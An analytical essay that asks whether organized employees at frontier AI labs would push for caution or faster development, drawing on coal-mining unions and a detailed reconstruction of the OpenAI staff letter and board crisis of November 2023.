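# Whether organized staff at frontier AI labs would push for safety or for speed

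## What the question is and how staff can act together

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. They depend on researchers and engineers who are scarce and hard to replace, and several writers have proposed that these employees could restrain the labs where governments have not. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, credits the early successes of staff campaigns to a shared culture and the shortage of AI talent. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states gain more from relying on powerful AI companies than from constraining them, so regulation alone will fall short and pressure from inside the companies has to supplement it. Paslaski (2024), in *Organized Labor Is Key to Governing Big Tech*, wants unions across the technology industry to constrain its largest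 companies, which Congress has not managed to do.

Paslaski's main evidence that staff have such power is their response when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Of roughly 770 employees, 738 threatened to quit unless he came back, and he returned within days. This was the largest action of its kind at a frontier lab, but it is an odd example for the purpose because it reinstated an executive and can hardly be said to have slowed AI development.

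### Strength and direction

Most of these proposals conflate the strength of staff pressure with its direction. Strength is whether the company gives way, and direction is whether the pressure moves the company toward more caution or faster development.

Most of the theory is about how much bargaining power staff have. Belfield borrows a definition from labor economics, in which bargaining power is the ability to impose costs on the other side when talks fail, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Lab staff have strong bargaining power by this definition. Their products need constant maintenance, so management cannot sit out a long dispute, and the big technology companies sell to consumers, so they have to care what consumers think. None of this shows what staff will ask for. Belfield takes the AI community's aims to be ethics, safety and benefit to society, though he accepts that people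 who favor working with militaries may turn out to be more united. Reis leaves the question more open, writing that AI workers can steer development towards harm or away from it.

The distinction matters because organizing gives staff more power to push for whatever they already want. If most employees want to go faster than their managers do, helping them organize makes the company less careful.

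### Four kinds of demand

Staff have made demands of at least four kinds, and only one is about speed.

- Who runs the company. The OpenAI letter of 2023 belongs here.
- What the product may be used for. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the US Department of Defense. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract.
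- How fast development goes. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that ever become necessary.
- What checks apply. Google DeepMind staff in Britain who voted in 2026 to unionize want, among other things, an independent ethics oversight body and a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds.

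A campaign of one kind is weak evidence about the others. An engineer may refuse to build targeting software and still want the next model released by spring. Lovely, who supports staff organizing, makes a similar distinction in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. He thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but he does not expect them to turn the labs away from building systems that replace human labor. Demands about leadership are even harder to interpret, because whether they favor safety or speed depends on what the preferred leader later does.

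Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, including slowing them when risks require it. Staff can demand a unilateral slowdown, in which one lab slows while its competitors carry on, or a coordinated one, in which several labs or countries slow together under a shared arrangement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the people building these systems increasingly agree that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no lab can risk slowing down alone. An employee can consistently hold both views. Such a person would sign a petition for an international framework but oppose a pause at their own company, so a signature on the petition doesn't show how the signer would act in a dispute at work.

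### What staff own and what they can do

Equity is the part of an employee's pay that comes as shares or rights to a share of profits. It gives staff a more direct interest in the company's value than salary alone does.

Vesting is the schedule on which an employee comes to own that equity. People who leave normally lose whatever has not yet vested. Suppose a researcher receives a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she keeps $1 million and loses the other $3 million.

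A tender offer is an arranged sale in which investors buy shares from employees of a private company. Staff at Google or Meta can sell vested shares on the stock market, but at a private lab a tender offer may be the only way to sell. Its date and price therefore matter a good deal to employees whose wealth is mostly in unsold shares.

Collective action is any demand or threat that two or more employees make together. Its forms differ in how much employees risk or give up and in how much the law protects them.

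Staff can write letters and petitions quickly, without an organization behind them. These have no legal force, and their influence depends on the number and standing of the signatories and on publicity.

A union is slower to build and, in the United States, narrower in its reach than many proposals assume. Federal labor law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. They can refuse to discuss most other subjects, probably including when to release a model or how large a training run should be. Paslaski thinks "terms and conditions" can be read somewhat broadly, and that unions can lobby legislators on whatever the company won't discuss. She also points to the Alphabet Workers Union at Google's parent company, which had more than 1,400 members when she wrote and has chosen not to seek official certification. Without certification, the union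 can campaign on any subject, but Alphabet can ignore it.

Staff can withdraw their labor by striking. In November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment, and the walkout helped end Google's requirement that full-time staff take disputes to private arbitration. Longer strikes are riskier. *What if AI safety employees unionised* explains that US employers may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over economic demands, though not for those who strike over unfair labor practices. The DeepMind organizers have considered a quieter "research strike", in which staff would keep making minor updates but hold back work that would significantly improve a core product such as Gemini, Google's AI model.

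Joint resignation is the strongest threat staff can make, but they lose their leverage once they carry it out. *What if AI safety employees unionised* proposes that employees pledge in advance to resign if the company crosses stated red lines, with a third party holding the names and telling the employer only how many have signed. The post acknowledges several difficulties. Many researchers are on visas that depend on their jobs. Few people will forfeit millions in unvested equity over a minor breach, so the threat is believable only if the red lines are grave, and by the time a company crosses a grave one, it may be too late for resignations to help. An employer who took the pledge seriously would also look for ways around its wording.

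### Would organized staff ask for caution?

Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and treats AI risk as a major cause, have debated this question. They discussed a proposal for a union of AI workers across many companies. Such a union would bargain with competing labs at the same time, so it could ask them all to slow down together, and no lab would fall behind by being cautious alone.

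The first objection was that nobody had shown AI workers to be more cautious than their bosses. One commenter who had discussed the idea with people at the labs thought that researchers and engineers might want speed at least as much as management does, because they enjoy working at the cutting edge, hope to change the world, or own equity. He recalled reports of people leaving Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too slow. Another commenter, also drawing on a few conversations, thought that lab employees worry less about safety than their managers do.

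Defenders of the proposal argued that unions commonly slow work, stop it or make it safer, and the main defender could not name one that had pushed for acceleration. He also said the question should be whether having to bargain with staff makes a company more cautious, and he thought it probably would, whatever the staff's own views. That seems too hasty, because bargaining slows a company down when the union asks for delay. In November 2023 the staff wanted to move quickly, and they got their way within days.

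One commenter offered a different defense, based on incentives. The commenter argued that managers collect much of the gain from a powerful new system while everyone shares the danger, so ordinary workers, who see little of the gain and may lose their jobs to automation, should weigh the danger more heavily. The commenter limited this argument to workers without stock options, but at frontier labs many of the people with the most leverage have them.

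The sharpest skeptic compared AI staff with the unions of fossil-fuel workers, police officers and dockworkers. Such unions exist to serve their members, whose interests can differ greatly from society's. On this view, a union of AI employees would want the company to commercialize aggressively, because that is what pays its members.

These arguments were informal and rested on recollection and a few private conversations. Other industries offer firmer evidence. In coal mining, the United Mine Workers of America provides one case of organized workers favoring safety and another of them favoring speed.

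Underground coal mining offers evidence that organized workers can favor caution. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared unionized and non-union underground bituminous mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Unionization was associated with 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths, with the clearest effects in larger mines. Morantz focused on these two measures because they are the least prone to biased reporting. The association does not prove that unions made the mines safer, and earlier research found no such benefit in the 1970s and 1980s. Morantz's result is consistent, though, with MacLaury's finding in *Government Regulation of Workers' Safety and Health, 1877-1917* that the first pressure for government action on dangerous American workplaces came mainly from labor groups.

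Coal miners' opposition to carbon limits is evidence that organized workers may not push for safety. In May 2024 the United Mine Workers of America asked a federal appeals court to review the Environmental Protection Agency's new greenhouse gas standards for power plants (*Petition for Review*, 2024). The rule required coal plants to capture their emissions or shut down, and the union's president, Cecil Roberts, gave jobs as the reason for the suit. He said in a statement that there were "no equivalent jobs ready or even in the pipeline" (The Hill, *Mine worker union challenges Biden climate rule in court*). The union also went to court in 2015, alongside the National Mining Association and the coal company Murray Energy, when the Obama administration published its own limits on power plant emissions (The Nation, *Big Coal Makes Its Move Against the EPA's Power Plant Rule*).

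The miners' union acted in its members' interests both times. It fought for safer mines because roof falls kill miners, and it fought limits on carbon dioxide because the gas harms the public at large while the limits eliminate miners' jobs. One critic of the AI union proposal had predicted this pattern, saying that workers often act on dangers to themselves but much less often on pollution.

A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would affect lab employees along with everyone else, which gives them some of the miner's reason for care. But they face no more of the danger than anyone else and stand to gain far more from speed. For staff who think a catastrophe is unlikely, the risk looks more like carbon emissions than a roof fall. Staff who think it is likely and near have a self-interested reason to push for safety. Which way staff push therefore depends on what they own and what they believe,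 and we can't tell from the comparison which way a given lab's employees will lean.

### The argument from displaced workers

The most developed argument that labor could slow AI development relies on workers outside the labs. In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) call for a lasting, enforceable international ban on frontier AI research and ask where the political force for one could come from. They first consider a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to use AI accidents as warning shots that would rally the public. They doubt that it is permissible to let serious accidents happen for that purpose, and they object that companies can pass off a small accident as a fixable glitch and that a dangerous system may give no warning.

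Mass unemployment, they argue, would be more effective. Job losses are hard to explain away and affect people who have never thought about AI risk, including small business owners as well as union members. Labor movements also have a better chance of coordinating across borders than a small elite of safety organizations. But the job losses have to come quickly. If automation is gradual, governments can quiet discontent with small concessions, and people who lose their jobs blame themselves for failing to retrain.

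Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge the uncomfortable implication that their strategy may, in the short run, favor speeding up automation and opposing measures that soften its effects, because workers have to be hurt by it before they mobilize. They concede that rapid unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, raise tensions between states and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They answer the objection that dangerous systems might arrive before the backlash by arguing that investors will not keep funding ever larger models unless products earn money along the way, so widespread automation should come first.

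The argument does not apply to lab employees. It depends on people who lose from AI progress and have nothing to gain from it, whereas researchers at frontier labs are, for now, among those who gain most. They may lose from it later. Lovely points out that they are working to automate their own jobs first, and that they will lose their leverage when they succeed.

### Five facts to record for each case

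Equity stakes, belief in the company's mission and the make-up of the workforce are the factors most likely to predict whether organized staff push for safety or for speed. Testing these predictors against real campaigns requires the same five facts about each campaign.

- The demand, in the words staff used, and which of the four kinds it belongs to. News coverage tends to file any protest at an AI company under "safety".
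- The share of staff who joined. Raw counts mislead here: 738 signatures were nearly the whole of OpenAI in 2023, while the 1,200 of July 2026 came from several companies with far more employees between them.
- The cost of joining. Signing a letter that the chief executive welcomes is cheap, and giving up unvested equity is not. The more a demand costs the people who make it, the more it reveals about what they want.
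- Management's stance. Senior executives were among the signatories of the 2026 petition, so it cannot count as staff overruling their bosses. Management may also be divided, as OpenAI's board and its chief executive were.
- The result, and how long it lasted. Google published a set of AI principles in June 2018, after the Maven protest; early in 2025, Lovely notes, it dropped the section of its AI policy that ruled out applications likely to cause harm.

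## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

Neither OpenAI's staff nor its investors had a formal say in who ran the company. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. It needed far more money than its donors had committed, so in 2019 it created a commercial arm in which investors could buy stakes, while the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. According to *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023), investors and employees had to accept that the founding charter came before their own financial interests.

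Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors and can vote them out. OpenAI's directors appointed their own successors, so employees with large stakes had no vote on who sat on the board. Neither did Microsoft, which had committed at least $13 billion. Microsoft could veto a merger or a change in the company's structure, but it had no board seat. Altman held no equity. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*, notes that this reduced his influence with the board, which, as Altman often pointed out, had the power to fire him.

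However many employees agreed with one another, then, they could not outvote the board. They could only make its decision expensive by leaving.

The board had six members at the start of November 2023. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The others were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If Altman and Brockman opposed a dismissal, all four of the others would have to vote for it.

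### The dismissal and the weekend talks

Many details of the crisis became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission, and a jury heard the case in Oakland in the spring of 2026. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and cautions that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

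In sworn testimony from October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible until several directors had left and most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. When the independent directors then asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that began by alleging a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with several of the people they concerned. He now thinks the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

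On Thursday 16 November the board voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and it told her that night. It told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday and published a short statement explaining that it had dismissed him because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Brockman as a director. Giles (2023) reported that evening, in *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*, that Brockman was leaving the company. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers also resigned.

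If the directors dismissed Altman to slow OpenAI down, the staff who demanded his return were in effect siding with speed. Some evidence suggests this was a motive. Mollman cites a Bloomberg report that Sutskever and Altman disagreed over how quickly to commercialize potentially dangerous capabilities. At the 2026 trial, the directors' reasons included concerns about safety protocols as well as the alleged lying.

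Other evidence points to honesty as the main issue. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quotes an internal memo in which Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, blamed "a breakdown in communication" and ruled out the company's safety practices as a cause. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in her first long interview on the subject. She and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

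The two explanations overlap, since a board cannot oversee risks that nobody tells it about. But the board's published reason was about candor, and a senior executive had told staff that safety was not involved, so staff had little reason to think they were reversing a decision to slow down.

By Saturday evening there were two plans for rebuilding OpenAI somewhere else. In Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, a 2026 podcast interview, Brockman recalled that a backup company, Phoenix, took shape at Altman's house that morning. Microsoft's lawyers drew up the other plan. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman before 8 a.m. that he had an idea, and by 8:30 p.m. a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., was ready to register as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

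Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

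Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives pressed the board to back down. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and others told the directors at one meeting that they had 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or the executive team would quit. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic.

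Investors were also campaigning, and had started before staff wrote their letter. Mollman reported that by Sunday morning Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and others were working to reinstate Altman and replace the board. They were already considering Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as a director. Altman had told investors he would want a new board if he came back.

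Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday, but the talks failed. That night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive in place of Murati, who had held the job for two days. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and Microsoft promised jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them.

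### What staff wrote

The six-paragraph letter to the board began circulating on Monday 20 November. Wired published the full text, and Neowin reprinted it in *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

The signers objected mainly to how the directors had handled the dismissal. They wrote that the process had jeopardized OpenAI's work and undermined its mission, and that the directors did not have the competence to oversee the company. They made four more specific charges:

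- The board had never supplied written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests.
- It had negotiated in bad faith with the leadership team.
- It had replaced Murati within two days, against the company's best interests.
- It had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission".

The complaint about evidence was reasonable, but two of the people who signed the letter had themselves contributed to written evidence. Sutskever signed despite having produced 52 pages of it. Murati, the first signatory, had supplied the screenshots, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). She still had doubts about Altman at the time of the trial, when she testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, as reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief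 says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

The quotation about destroying the company was roughly accurate. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that, at a meeting with the directors, the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly than that.

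Her answer makes sense as a reading of the nonprofit's duties. OpenAI's stated mission is to develop AI safely and for the benefit of all humanity, and in some cases the company's ceasing to exist could serve that mission better. Sutskever testified under oath that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which the answer would be yes, but that in November 2023 his answer was definitely no. Staff treated her remark as proof that the directors were unfit, an understandable reaction from people whose jobs were at stake.

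The signers demanded that all current directors resign and that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they threatened to leave for Microsoft's new subsidiary, where they said Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone. They first wrote that they "may choose to resign", but two sentences later that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board complied.

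The signers mentioned safety once, in the opening paragraph, where they wrote that OpenAI's work on AI safety and governance "shapes global norms". They presented this work as one of the achievements the board had put at risk. They used the word "mission" four times, always to accuse the board of betraying it or to argue that their own proposal would serve it better. They did not mention the speed of development, the timing of releases or the balance between research and products. They also did not say what they expected Altman to change or keep once he returned.

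Staff who wanted more caution and staff who wanted the next model released sooner could therefore both have signed the letter in good conscience. Only the board's readiness to see the company destroyed raised a question of principle about safety, which was whether OpenAI's survival should ever give way to its mission. The signers acted as if it should not, at least in their circumstances.

### How many signed, and how

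The number of signatures rose quickly on Monday. That morning, the journalist Kara Swisher reported that 505 of 700 employees had signed. By early afternoon on the East Coast, Engadget had updated its story to more than 700 of about 770. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed, or 97 percent, people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times in a report that The Irish Times published as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Field gives a final figure of more than 750. Paslaski's figure is 738, and the differences probably reflect when each person counted.

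All these numbers come from the signers' side or from unnamed sources. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter and found signatures from a majority of the staff, but it could not independently confirm that every signature came from an employee (*Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). A company spokesperson confirmed only that the board had received the letter. Even if a few names were false, most of the staff would still have signed, because the lowest count that day was well over half the company.

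Employees had threatened to resign before the letter appeared. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. His account was secondhand, and he worked for a company that stood to gain from the departures. Still, he was writing privately and before anyone could know how the crisis would end, which makes his email better evidence than most later recollections. On Monday the letter made the threat public, with a list of names.

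Senior managers helped that list grow. Murati and other executives signed, and on Monday morning she and several colleagues posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Altman replied to many of these posts with heart emojis. In the letter, the signers praised the leadership team for working around the clock, recounted its talks with the board, and adopted its proposal that the directors resign. Employees who signed were therefore agreeing with nearly everyone they reported to and defying only the four board members.

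Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that everyone at OpenAI was united and that there was no civil war. That was close to the truth, since 97 percent of staff had signed. But the published list would have made the few holdouts conspicuous to colleagues, and it is impossible to tell from the count alone how many people signed to avoid standing out.

Sutskever's signature drew the most attention. He testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. According to The Irish Times, staff put increasing pressure on him over the weekend to change his position. On Monday morning he posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company.

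Sutskever explained his reversal in court in 2026 by saying "I didn't want it to be destroyed", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. This fits his earlier testimony that destroying OpenAI would have been wrong at that point. He also said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his equity, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth.

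Brockman remembers Sutskever's post as the moment that changed everything. Its effect must have come more through morale and publicity than through votes, because three of the four remaining directors still opposed Altman after Sutskever changed sides. Sutskever had helped write the case against Altman, and he was the last co-founder on the board and the only remaining director who worked at the company.

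### The settlement

The directors did not give way on Monday, even with 747 names on the letter. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that the board was prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Shear said he would hire an independent investigator to look into the dismissal and write a report within 30 days. He also wrote that the dismissal had not been over any specific disagreement on safety. Late that night Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning.

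On Tuesday the negotiations turned to who would sit on a new board. Altman proposed Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. He also proposed that he return as chief executive and that Taylor lead the investigation into his dismissal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, worried that Altman's future would depend on Summers, whom Smith called "so mercurial". Altman replied that he would accept that to save the company. OpenAI announced the agreement that night. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he was back five days after the board dismissed him.

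Staff got most of what they had asked for:

| Demand in the letter | Outcome |
|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chair; Summers, not Hurd, took the other new seat |
| Reinstate Altman and Brockman | Both returned to the company, but neither had a seat on the initial new board |

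In a message to staff and others on 30 November, Taylor (2023) said the board would focus on stabilizing the company, recruiting a qualified and diverse board and improving governance, and that he intended to leave once this transitional work was complete. He was still OpenAI's chairman when he testified at the Musk trial in May 2026, and Altman was still chief executive.

### Why the board gave in

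The directors chose Shear over Altman on Sunday night and took Altman back on Tuesday night. In between, Microsoft made its job offer public, nearly the whole staff signed the letter, and Sutskever changed sides. Venture capital investors also explored legal action, which one person at a fund told the Financial Times could come the next day, without saying what form it would take. The order of events alone is not enough to establish which of these changed the board's mind.

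The best evidence comes from Toner, one of the directors who had to decide. She testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else had "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said the offer made it much more believable that employees would leave together and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Toner had an obvious interest in presenting the reversal as forced on the board, but her account matches what the directors did. Before Microsoft's offer was public, they had refused to yield to the executives' ultimatum and to the early promises of resignation.

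Microsoft's offer was partly a response to staff. Nadella testified that he made it because employees were planning to quit en masse and he did not want them to start a separate company or go to competitors. The early threats therefore led to the offer, which then made the threat in Monday's letter far more serious. It makes little sense to credit the whole result to either the staff or Microsoft.

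The offer also reduced what staff stood to lose by carrying out their threat. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of 770 people, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. In the letter, staff mentioned only an assurance of positions, and it is unclear how many knew that Microsoft might also replace their equity. Staff also had money at stake in a pending tender offer, which Fortune (2023) considered almost certain to fail without Altman.

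Without the letter, Microsoft could still have hired Altman, Brockman and the researchers who had already resigned, and the directors could have tried to run the rest of OpenAI under Shear. Once 97 percent of the staff had signed, the directors had to consider that almost nobody might be left to run it with. Some signers might have stayed, but the directors could find out only by refusing the demands and waiting to see who left. If they had guessed wrong, they might not have been able to undo the damage.

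Investors probably mattered less on their own. They had wanted Altman back from the start, but the board still rejected him on Sunday, and its legal position was strong. Microsoft was a partial exception, because OpenAI depended on it for computing power and Mollman doubted that OpenAI could survive without its support. But Nadella said publicly that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and would back Altman wherever he worked. The pressure Toner described came from the job offer, which could hurt OpenAI only if employees accepted it.

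Microsoft had a more direct influence over who replaced the old directors. In the texts of 21 November, Nadella, Scott and Smith discussed possible board members with Altman, approving some and rejecting others. Many of the candidates' names became public in May 2026, when an unredacted version of the messages became an exhibit during Nadella's testimony. GeekWire reported that Scott's "strong, strong no" had been for Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one. This is legally true, but the directors were choosing from people whom Altman and Microsoft could accept. Staff had suggested two people in their letter, one of whom investors were already considering.

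Musk's lawyers argued that the change replaced directors who knew about AI safety and governance with people who would protect Microsoft's financial interests. Nadella answered that he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety"; he thought the board needed the maturity to keep OpenAI from collapsing. The day after the settlement, Fortune (2023) expected the episode to take OpenAI further from its "safety-first roots" and to leave Nadella with less resistance to his "need for speed". Staff had asked for neither outcome in their letter. They had used their leverage to remove the directors and bring Altman back, and had largely left him and Microsoft to decide what kind of board would follow.

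## Why nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed

Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the letter demanding the return of Altman, who had led the company's commercial expansion, but the signers expressed no view on the pace of development. The few who have since explained themselves give very different reasons. There is some evidence for each of seven motives: money, loyalty to Altman, anger at his unexplained dismissal, fear that the company would collapse, belief that the mission needed the company, the option of leaving easily for Microsoft, and pressure from colleagues. Most of these could have moved employees who favored caution as easily as those who favored speed, so the signatures don't show that staff wanted faster development.

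### The share sale

Many employees expected to sell shares within weeks. Fortune (2023) reported in October that OpenAI was negotiating a tender offer at a valuation of $86 billion. That was about three times the company's April valuation, which HRKatha, a human resources news site, puts at around $28 billion. According to The Information, investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, from employees and other holders.

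If current employees had sold the whole $1 billion, the average across 770 people would have been about $1.3 million. The true average was probably lower, because former employees and earlier investors could sell too. The amounts would also have differed widely between early employees and people who had joined that summer.

The dismissal immediately put the share sale in doubt. Clark, Holmes and Victor's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that the sale was in its final stages and could have closed in December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price. Fortune reported on Monday that investors had not yet wired any money. Thrive kept preparing the offer on the assumption that it could lure Altman back, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft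 unless board quits*. After Altman returned, employees had until 5 January 2024 to opt in, and the investors completed the purchase in February at the original valuation (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation*, 2024).

So employees had a good deal of money at stake, and Altman's return looked like the only way to save it. But carrying out the threat would have cost them the same money. Beltran (2023) reported that investors already feared OpenAI might become worthless if Altman went to Microsoft. A mass walkout would have made that outcome much more likely. Anyone who signed purely for financial reasons must have expected the board to give in or Microsoft to cover the loss.

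Wanting to save the share sale is also poor evidence of wanting to develop AI faster. An employee who planned to cash out in December needed the valuation to hold for a few weeks, but she may not have cared when the next model shipped. A safety researcher with vested shares had the same reason as a product manager to want the sale to go through.

### Loyalty to Altman, and fear of him

In *OpenAI staff uneasy after Sam Altman's return*, Matsakis and Albergotti report that a senior staffer said a week after Altman's return that employees were happy to have him back. But a number of employees had begun looking for jobs at competing AI companies even after it was clear that he would return. One of those companies, Cohere, received several inquiries within days. Because 97 percent of staff signed the letter, most of the people who inquired had probably signed it, and devotion to Altman is unlikely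 to have been their only reason.

Toner thinks many employees supported Altman's return because they were afraid of him. She said in a 2024 interview that they had seen him retaliate and worried about what might happen to them, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

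Both accounts deserve some skepticism, because Toner and McCauley lost their seats after the staff revolt and McCauley was repeating what others had told the board. But employees did have reason to worry. Signers could expect to work for Altman however the dispute ended, at OpenAI if the board gave in and at Microsoft if it held out. Anyone who didn't sign risked working for a boss who knew they had not supported him. That risk explains the last 200 signatures better than the first 500, which employees had added by Monday morning, when Altman had just lost his negotiation with the board.

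### A dismissal without an explanation

Employees had received a short statement about candor and a memo that ruled out safety as the cause of the dismissal. Nadella, whose company, Microsoft, was OpenAI's largest investor, said in court that even he never got a clear explanation. The senior staffer who spoke to Matsakis and Albergotti said colleagues had repeatedly been told that the dispute was not over AI safety, but not what it was over. Someone familiar with the negotiations also told the reporters that neither the risks of OpenAI's technology nor the pace of its progress had led to the dismissal.

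Toner's testimony suggests why the directors found it hard to say more. She described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). A pattern like that is much harder to explain in a press release than one serious breach.

The board's failure to explain why it fired Altman accounts well for the signers' anger, but less well for their demands. Staff who mainly wanted the facts could have asked the board to publish its evidence, or asked for an independent investigation and waited for the result. On Monday Shear promised an investigation, but people kept signing. Most of them stayed when Altman came back, even though they still had no explanation.

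### Fear of collapse and belief in the mission

Of all the signers, Sutskever has the best-documented opinion of Altman, and he signed despite it. He had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty. At the 2026 trial, he called switching sides a "Hail Mary" to save the company, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

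Sutskever signed even though he cared about safety. He helped lead the Superalignment team, which studied how to keep future AI systems under human control, and he testified that in the long term it was doing OpenAI's most important work (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*). Microsoft's offer probably did not start his change of heart. He avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know about the offer at first, according to Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*.

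Money could still have influenced him. He has denied worrying about his equity in 2023, but he would have lost a great deal if the company had fallen apart. His stake was worth roughly $7 billion by the time of the trial.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave the jury a clearer account of signing for safety reasons. She had feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be even less committed to safety than OpenAI. She signed the letter threatening to join Microsoft because she hoped it would prevent that move. Musk's lawyers had called her to help show that OpenAI had drifted from its mission. Her signature in support of Altman did not help their case, so she had little reason to invent this motive for them.

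Campbell did not get the outcome she wanted. According to The Mendocino Voice, she testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones and that the company turned from research toward commercial products. She left after OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team, which worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. She signed because she thought OpenAI's survival would be better for safety, but an employee can make that choice and still end up with less safety.

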